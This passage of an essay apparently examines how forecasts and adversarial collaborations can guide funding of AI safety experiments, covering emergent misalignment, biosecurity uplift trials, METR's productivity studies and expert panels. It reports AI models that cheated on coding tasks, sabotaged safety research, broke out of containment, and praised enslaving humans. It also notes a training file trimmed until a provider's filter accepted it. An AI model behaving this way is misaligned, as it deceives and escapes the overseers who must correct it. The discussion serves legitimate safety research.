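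Suppose researchers train a bad goal into a model, apply safety training and see the bad behavior stop. One camp thinks the training taught the model to hide the goal, and the other thinks it removed the goal. A neutral moderator gives each theory a 50% chance of being right. The researchers can run only one experiment. They could test the model in many new situations to see whether the bad behavior returns, or use an interpretability tool to search for the goal inside the model.

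| | New situations | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if the goal is hidden | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a positive result if the goal is gone | 40% | 2% |
| Moderator's chance of a positive result | 55% | 16% |
| Moderator's belief in hiding after a positive | 64% | 94% |
| Moderator's belief in hiding after a negative | 33% | 42% |
| Expected information gain | 0.067 bits | 0.123 bits |

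The camps' predictions differ by about the same amount for both experiments, 30 percentage points and 28, but the search is worth nearly twice as much. The search will probably find nothing, and the moderator's estimate will then change only slightly. But a positive result would be 15 times as likely if the goal were hidden as if it were gone. The search is also worth more when the calculation starts from a hiding theorist's 80% or a removal theorist's 20%.

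If the search finds the goal, Bayes' rule raises the hiding theorist's probability that the goal was hidden from 80% to 98%, and the removal theorist's from 20% to 79%. If the removal theorist then says that the tool gives false alarms 20% of the time, not 2%, their probability would rise only to 27%. Kahneman described people avoiding unwelcome results in this way, but if the original rate is in writing, others can at least see that it changed.

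The researchers could also check the false alarm rate in advance by running the tool on models that never had the goal. If the true rate were 20%, the search would be worth only 0.010 bits, and they should test the model in new situations instead.

INTREPID, another consortium with Templeton funding, is using a scheme of this kind to compare IIT with two other theories of consciousness. One of them, active inference, implies that what a person consciously sees changes only when the brain actively samples the world, by moving the eyes or shifting attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a moving pattern makes a stationary target vanish from awareness. Participants either look toward where the target was or keep their eyes still while the image moves to reproduce the same view. Active inference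 predicts that the target will reappear sooner when the eyes move. The rival theories predict, with less confidence, either no difference or a difference in the same direction.

The theorists recorded how confident they were in their predictions, which affects how much a result counts for or against each theory. Suppose active inference gives an earlier reappearance a 90% chance and IIT gives it 60%. Observing it would raise the odds on active inference against IIT by half, while not observing it would cut them to a quarter. The experiment mainly puts active inference at risk, so INTREPID has designed other experiments around the other theories. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) explain how to combine all the results into one measure of support for each theory in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*. INTREPID was still collecting data when Robinson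 and colleagues published their protocol.

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the theories under consideration, so if both theories in a contest are wrong, as Cogitate's results might suggest, the one that fails less badly will still gain probability. The sides should therefore reserve some probability for "neither" and state what results they would expect in that case.

Software can already do parts of this work in simple settings. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a system that combines language-model agents representing rival theories with a program that picks informative experiments. In simulations with three theories of how people sort things into categories, the system identified the theory that had produced the data, though less reliably in the hardest settings.

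### Whose minds changed

Of the three collaborations with results, only the one on minority salience reports that the opponents' confidence converged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of 29 scholars from other projects, nobody said that the results had favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Some scholars did change their minds, and one discovered that an analytical choice by their own team had caused part of the conflict. The survey relied on self-reports and included nobody from an abandoned project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

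A funder choosing between research programs may care less about whether the opponents change their views than about whether onlookers, including the funder, do. The Nautilus essay suggests that a field can progress through such changes even if the adversaries don't budge. After Cogitate's first results, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* concluded that IIT had not won but that its rival had done worse. The 124 signatories of the open letter were far less impressed with IIT. These reactions don't show how much the results changed anyone's views, because the consortium did not publish a survey of onlookers before and after. For an AI experiment, a funder could ask 30 researchers outside both camps for their probabilities before and after the results, at little cost.

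### What AI safety experiments could copy

Fixed predictions are the easiest feature to copy. They should cover disappointing results as well as dramatic ones, since participants in the AI risk collaboration disagreed even about what a plain yes would mean. Researchers could also follow Cogitate by settling their analysis on one dataset and testing it on another. This is easier with AI models than with patients, because researchers can train many copies and know which contain a planted goal.

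Shared measures are harder to agree on. Participants thought the question about instrumental convergence was important but rejected its proposed test, so the veto that Bowes and colleagues used would probably have excluded it. Skeptics might veto every experiment on deliberately corrupted models, but that would at least save a funder from paying for one in the hope of persuading them. A veto also narrows the findings, and the results of Bowes and colleagues apply only to the one measure that survived it.

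Cogitate took about five years to present results and nearly two more to publish them in *Nature*. That pace would not suit AI research, because any AI model in such a study would be obsolete by publication. Experiments on models can be much faster, but one or two may not be enough. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* argues that a decade-long debate needs an extended program with long-term funding.

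Workspace theory and IIT also both imply something about what should happen in a person's brain during an experiment, whereas an estimate of existential risk by 2100 implies very little about how a model will behave in a test. Forecasters who disagree about that risk would have to test an intermediate claim, such as whether safety training hides bad goals or removes them, and its effect on U might be small. Suppose Ben thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and would put U at 0.6% if training hides bad goals and 0.4% if it removes them. An experiment that settled the question would then move his estimate by only 0.1 percentage points.

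## Forecasts of the results of particular AI experiments

A forecast of a particular experiment's result can be checked within months. In 2025 and 2026, several teams collected such forecasts before running or releasing AI studies. Most groups of forecasters got something important wrong, and their errors are relevant to whether a funder should look for experiments whose results experts predict differently.

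### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on insecure code. In each training example, a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security hole that the reply didn't mention. The trained model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice, and proposed inviting leading Nazis to a dinner party. The team called this emergent misalignment. It disappeared when they removed the security holes from the examples, and mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

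Before publishing the emergent misalignment results, the team checked whether other researchers would have predicted them. They gave people who didn't know the results a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, whom thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans could point to the survey when people on social media called the finding obvious. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls it "a little survey" and gives no scores, so his account shows that respondents were surprised but not how unlikely they thought the results were.

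Hiding the real results in a list was a good idea, because people who are asked about a single strange result will guess that it happened. But the comparison is fair only if the other items on the list are equally specific, because a specific outcome is less likely than a general one that includes it. A researcher might have expected some misbehavior outside coding and still been surprised by the result involving Hitler.

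### Surprise as a measure of an experiment's worth

The standard measure of surprise is the logarithm of 1 ÷ p, where p is the probability someone gave to what happened. Suppose researchers give a result a 2% chance. Their surprise is 5.6 bits if it happens and 0.03 bits if it doesn't. Their expected surprise, which is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities, is only 0.14 bits. If they instead think the result is equally likely to happen or not, their surprise will be 1 bit either way.

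Expected surprise is also an upper bound on belief VOI, because forecasters can't expect to learn more about U from a result than they expect to learn from it in total. A funder who ranks studies by how much forecasters expect to learn will therefore favor the experiment with even odds, although the result with a 2% chance would be much more surprising if it occurred.

A surprising result is useful when it counts against a theory that people were relying on. Improbability alone is not enough, since any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards is extremely improbable but uninformative. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, treats the survey as evidence of a useful surprise, calling the failure to anticipate the result "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

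Surprising results are also more likely to be mistakes. Suppose researchers in a field give an effect a 2% chance of being real, and experiments of this kind report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. Even if the experiments always detect a real effect, a positive result raises the chance that the effect is real to only 29%, so most of the value then comes from replication.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment in models that reason in writing before they answer, and that Anthropic reproduced it with something close to its normal training. Anthropic gave a model coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and it tried to sabotage safety research when researchers had it work on a real codebase.

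The meaning of the effect is less certain. Evans tentatively suggests that it is easier for a model to act as a generally bad assistant than as one that is malicious only about code. But *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes similar results from harmless training data. Among coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned for models trained on odd aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for models trained on scatological ones, compared with about 4% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the choice of questions, and can reflect lost ability rather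 than bad intent.

Surprise at the result also didn't necessarily lead to worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote that he wouldn't have predicted it and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it as a sign that a model's good qualities are linked, which might keep AI systems useful for longer before they become dangerous. He also said it didn't change the outcome he ultimately expected.

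### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a July 2025 study of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

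Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. Under the averaging rule, an expert whose estimates exactly matched the medians could have put the chance of a model reaching that level at no more than 20%, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that they should multiply their risk estimates by five. The institute didn't say in its announcement whether they did. When it later asked a different panel about nearly the same event, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. This is a reason to doubt that passing the test had the effect the experts predicted, but it doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, because the second panel had a larger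 share of generalists.

This is difficult partly because people must guess how the world would respond. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### A trial with 153 novices

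Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helps untrained people in a laboratory, which a written test can't show. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading language models, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was how many completed three tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

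For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before anyone knew the trial's results. The table compares some of the median forecasts with the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
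|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst. This is true of their forecasts of the success rates, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But the trial was about how much AI helps, and on that the virologists were closer than the superforecasters. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, and the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double it. The observed ratio was 0.8. The virologists overestimated how well novices would do in general more than they overestimated how much AI would help.

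The forecast for the language-model group was clearly too high, since 27% would have meant about 21 successes and there were four. The trial provides weaker evidence about the size of AI's effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The panel's medians imply odds 2.7 times as high, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the panel expected. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the panel's ratio of 2.25.

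The models did seem to help with some steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and the language-model group finished about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The models available to the novices included o3, which had matched the virologists on the written test. AI would have seemed years ahead of expectations from the test alone and behind them from the trial alone. Funding both kinds of study therefore informs estimates of biological risk better than funding a second benchmark.

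### Whether the trial changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later they surveyed 65 of the 77 forecasters again, after showing them the trial's results. Of these, 26 had lowered their estimates, 30 had not changed them and nine had raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

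This trial is the only study in this section that measured changes in belief about a risk, and the changes were modest. In the first survey, the middle half of the panel's forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so the trial addressed only a small part of the disagreement. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and either could explain the change.

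The panel also forecast how a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models would change its estimate of outbreak risk. If 25% of the language-model group succeeded and 5% of the others did, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The experts in the July study forecast a larger, fivefold increase for the written test, even though a trial is more direct evidence of what a novice can do. Different people answered the two questions, but the difference suggests that at least one of the conditional forecasts was poorly thought through.

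### AI tools and programming speed

The evaluation group METR also studies how much AI speeds up software work, because faster programming could speed up AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from large projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task.

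| Who estimated | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The experts knew the study's design, and METR paid them for accuracy. They came from two professions with different reasons to be right or wrong, yet both groups predicted almost the same speedup, and AI actually slowed the developers down. After weeks of working both with and without AI, the developers still thought it had saved them time. They weren't bad at estimating in general, since the correlation between their forecasts of how long tasks would take and the actual times was about 0.6.

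The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues also warned against generalizing from the result. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the codebases averaged over a million lines, conditions in which AI then had the least to add.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. It considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks that developers probably gained more from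 AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new figures understate the gain. It is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks.

A survey from May 2026 provides a little evidence on whether people absorbed the first result. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, midway through the period when the trial had found a slowdown, and reported a gain of 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other subgroup, and METR suspects they had the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains in mind. If so, the trial made the people closest to it more cautious, though AI may also help less with the work METR's staff do.

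### Tests designed by people with different expectations

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al.) introduced CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. The project's 17 members come from universities, government, industry and nonprofits and hold a range of views about AI's future. They give an AI agent one long, messy task and study closely what it does. In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It made two errors, one of which a person had to correct.

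The next experiment addressed whether AI will soon do AI research by itself, a question that divides forecasters of AI risk. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote.

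Twelve collaborators, who knew the setup but not the research questions, made predictions before they saw any results.

| Prediction | Collaborators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A grade of "weak accept" or better | Median 30% | Both papers rejected |
| Some findings of interest to the original authors | Median 60% | Yes |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
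| A loop of errors the agent can't escape | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 expected them | None found |

The collaborators predicted the main result roughly correctly but were wrong about the engineering. The two agents rented processors, debugged them and ran hundreds of experiments, and people fixed only one software bug for them. But the agents showed poor judgment. Each dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours on the basis of small tests, and neither changed course when AI reviewers kept rejecting its drafts.

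Two-thirds of the collaborators had said that the agent's scaffold might cause a failure. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and the agent failed in much the same ways. Collecting possible excuses beforehand and testing the most common one is a practical answer to Kahneman's complaint that people always find an excuse for an unwelcome result.

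CRUX is not a full adversarial collaboration, however. The core team designed and ran the study, and some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team discloses this and reports that the coauthors disagreed over whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into early conclusions. But it doesn't report separate predictions for optimists and skeptics, or what either group believed afterward. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI might accelerate AI research without being able to do open-ended projects, so someone who expects rapid progress could accept every finding and keep the same forecast.

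### Disagreement and surprise are different signals

In these cases, the largest surprises came where forecasters agreed. Researchers didn't expect emergent misalignment, most participants in the July study expected AI to reach the virology threshold after 2030, and two groups of experts gave nearly identical forecasts of a speedup that METR didn't find. Wide disagreement was a weaker guide to surprises. The biology panel disagreed about how many novices would succeed, but every group's median was too high for both halves of the trial.

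These five or so cases were chosen partly because they were surprising, so they can't show how often confident experts are wrong. They are therefore not a good reason for funders to look for agreement among forecasters. People write about forecasts that failed, and Evans's team ran its survey because it already had a strange result to explain. Many other experiments must have come out as predicted without anyone recording the forecasts.

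A hypothetical example shows how the two signals come apart. Three panels forecast whether an experiment will have a positive result.

| Panel | Disagreement | Average surprise if positive | Average surprise if negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 2% | None | 5.6 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Everyone says 50% | None | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half say 5%, half say 95% | Large | 2.2 bits | 2.2 bits |

The third experiment is the safest to fund because half the panel will be badly wrong whatever the result. This is why disagreement between forecasters is a reason to fund an experiment. The first experiment will usually teach the panel almost nothing, but an unexpected result would surprise them more than any result from the other two. The forecasters are all similarly uncertain about the second experiment, so a funder who looked only for disagreement would pass over it even though nobody knows the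 answer.

The value of the first experiment depends on whether the 2% forecast is accurate. If results that experts call 2% likely happen 10% of the time, the average surprise is 0.59 bits, about four times what the panel expects. The experiment could then be a better buy than the even-odds one if it cost half as much. To check how often such results happen, a funder could require every grantee to collect forecasts before a study and publish them whatever the result. After a few years, the funder would learn from these records how far to trust experts when they confidently agree about AI. Researchers in other fields already use forecasts to help choose which studies to replicate.

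It may be possible to correct some forecasts sooner. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of social science experiments tend to overestimate the effects of treatments, and forecasters did the same in both the laboratory trial and METR's first study. The biology panel now largely agrees about a repeat of the trial in 2026. Its median forecast is that 7% of the language-model group would succeed, and the middle half of its forecasts range only from 6% to 7.5%, so a funder guided by disagreement would not pay for the repeat. But the panel's median forecast for that group in the original trial was five times too high, and AI models have improved since. A result of 25% in the repeat would also more than double the panel's estimate of the risk.

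### Results that nobody lists

Forecasters can't assign even a low probability to a result that no one has thought of, and no one had thought of emergent misalignment until Betley and his colleagues saw it. Betley recounts in *finding emergent misalignment* that they were testing whether a model trained to write insecure code would know that it writes insecure code. OpenAI's system rejected the training file, and the experiment sat in a backlog of failures until Betley returned to it while strengthening a paper they had already submitted.

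Betley removed suspicious examples until the file passed. While trying out the trained model, he asked it how well it was aligned with human values, which was not the point of the experiment, and was surprised that it rated itself low. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. They then asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs, and one answer was clearly misaligned.

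The final wording of that question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak. Betley thinks the team was very lucky and that other researchers may have come just as close to important results without noticing them.

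A survey of cruxes could not have selected this experiment for its result, because nobody had asked whether training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis. If forecasters on both sides had been asked in advance about the study Betley originally planned, they would probably have called it a minor test of self-knowledge with no bearing on extinction. Funders who choose research by forecaster disagreement therefore need a separate budget for exploration. It could pay researchers to return to abandoned experiments, and to ask a few hundred open-ended questions of every model that a safety project trains, whatever the project is about.

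## Whether beliefs moved as evidence arrived, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast more than 30 events that might happen by 2030, and estimated how each would change their view of existential risk. By December 2026, one of those events had happened and several others were close to happening. Nobody seems to have checked with the participants whether their views changed as they had predicted. Other surveys show that forecasters now expect AI to have more impact, but provide almost no evidence about whether the same people changed their estimates of risk.

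### The 2023 questions in December 2026

The table covers five of the questions. U is existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. As before, every forecast is a separate median.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, skeptics | Concerned group's U: after yes, after no | Skeptics' U: after yes, after no | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or another famous open problem | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% | Happened |
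| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65%, 70% | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% | Depends on "reliably" |
| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 21% | 0.20%, 0.10% | About level |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI because it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 18% | 0.20%, 0.12% | Depends on "disable" |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.10% | Open |

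The forecasting question with a clear yes is in mathematics. Todd (2026) shows in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost nobody predicted how fast AI would advance in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to a Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, so their skepticism didn't come from expecting less of AI. Neither group thought it would matter much for extinction risk. Under Rosenberg and colleagues' rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to agree that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution.

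The coding question is harder to settle. METR estimates how long a software task would take a human expert at the point where a model's success rate drops below 80%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model was just over three hours. Models have improved since then, but a measure based on an 80% success rate can't show that AI reliably writes bug-free code.

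The forecasting question specifies a contest in 2030 on 100 questions, half of them without an easy base rate, such as who will win a close mayoral race in a small town. Nobody has held such a contest. The nearest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but parity would not be enough, because the question requires AI to be more accurate. Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. It says the statistical extrapolation used to account for the time difference becomes less reliable every month.

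The power-seeking question lists many qualifying behaviors, including hacking and getting around the developer's attempts to restrict the system. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). That looks like qualifying behavior. But the developer must also attempt to "disable or destroy" the system in response, and the question's wording leaves unclear whether pausing a model, cutting off its internet access or retraining it would count, and who would decide.

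The evaluator question was the best convergent crux in 2023, and it remains open. In early tests in 2023, METR found that GPT-4 could not replicate on its own. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models could do many of the steps, such as renting computing power, but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks. Models are much stronger now. A yes requires all three abilities, shown in the real world or in a test that closely simulates it, and the evaluators decide what counts as effective. If they disagree, a panel must work out what most of them believe.

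### Announced changes that are too small to detect

The median skeptic expected to give a probability of 0.12% if AI solved one of the famous problems and 0.10% if it didn't. During the eight weeks of the 2023 study, the skeptics' median rose by the same amount, from 0.10% to 0.12%, though none of these events happened. A new survey of 11 people could not distinguish the effect of the mathematics result from ordinary drift.

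A skeptic who is still at 0.1% today may therefore be doing what they said they would. The evaluator question would be a better test, because some skeptics, such as Gus and Kim, expected to raise their estimates at least tenfold if the answer was yes. If evaluators report a yes, the institute could check within weeks whether those skeptics raised their estimates as expected.

The institute doesn't seem to have published a later survey of either the 22 participants or the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. Resolving the skeptics' top question will require surveying those superforecasters in 2030, because the answer depends on what they think then. Surveying them every year would cost little and show when any change in their views began.

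More recent studies have recorded other changes in belief that forecasters announced in advance. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance, and how it would affect society, under several hypothetical scenarios. If one of those scenarios occurs, METR can survey the same 18 people again.

The single questions may also have missed what matters about fast progress. James, one of the 2023 skeptics, said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. James expected AGI to take a long time to arrive, more time to become misaligned, and then a long time to kill everyone. Someone with this view has little reason to react to one mathematical proof, but should become more worried if AI in general arrives decades early. A skeptic who relies mainly on the difficulty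 of killing everyone has less reason to change their mind.

### Who underestimated AI

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
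| Length of software task completed with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| First solution of a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

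Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The institute's 2025 accuracy check had also found that experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters on the two tests in the table, but AI still beat his forecasts by months or years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by December 2027.

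Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Several of the forecasts that did miss share a cause. Todd explains that progress sped up after 2024, and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. That mistake alone would have led a forecaster to expect too little progress on every test score in the table.

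Forecasters who were wrong about AI capabilities have a reason to revise their risk estimates only if they thought the risk depended on capabilities. Both 2023 groups already thought AI would probably outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100. A forecaster who was already nearly sure of this could accept every row of Todd's table and change only their estimate of when it would happen.

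### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best evidence on whether expectations changed comes from a survey that repeatedly questions the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its early waves contained the same kind of mistake that Todd found elsewhere. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040.

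In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how much AI will matter by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table includes only people who answered both times.

| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
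| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and both groups' estimates rose. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the gap on extinction risk narrowed mainly because the experts became less worried. The most common answer among superforecasters in LEAP also changed, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

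Individual changes were more mixed than the averages suggest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. The results are good evidence that superforecasters came to expect a larger impact from AI over those nine months, but not that they came to fear it more, because a technology as important as agriculture could be very good or very bad. In the same 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

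### Estimates of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It also asked respondents to suppose that AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians, from two of the institute's reports, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

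| AI-related catastrophe | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

These figures come from one survey, so they can't show a trend, and they predate the July containment breach and the September mathematics result. But they imply that an expert with these forecasts who moved ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise their risk estimate for 2100 by 0.8 points. The institute could ask the same experts for their scenario probabilities and risk estimates again, and check whether those who now expect faster progress have raised their risk estimates by about that much.

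The LEAP experts therefore gave much more weight to the overall pace of progress than the 2023 groups gave to single achievements. This could be because the groups were made up of different people, or because the rapid scenario combines many abilities while a question about bug-free code covers only one. The panel's written explanations give some support to the second reading, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

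### Why a different survey can't show a change of mind

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In 2026, LEAP experts put the chance of a similar event at 5%. The tournament's experts were a convenience sample with many ties to effective altruism, whereas LEAP recruits from industry, academia and policy. Because the samples differ, we can't conclude from these figures that experts became less worried while AI beat their forecasts.

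A change in who answers can easily produce a fall this large. Suppose 60 people in a survey of 100 put the risk at 12% and 40 put it at 2%, so the median is 12%. If the next survey has 40 people who say 12% and 60 who say 2%, the median will be 2%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Forecasters can seem to have become more worried because the question changed. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. But the tournament's definition required AI that could fully replace human labor or cause an equally profound transformation, while LEAP's covers only non-physical work. LEAP's forecasters were also predicting when most of the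 panel will agree that AGI exists. Some superforecasters probably did shorten their timelines, as the repeated question on AI's impact suggests, but comparing 13% with 40% can't show by how much.

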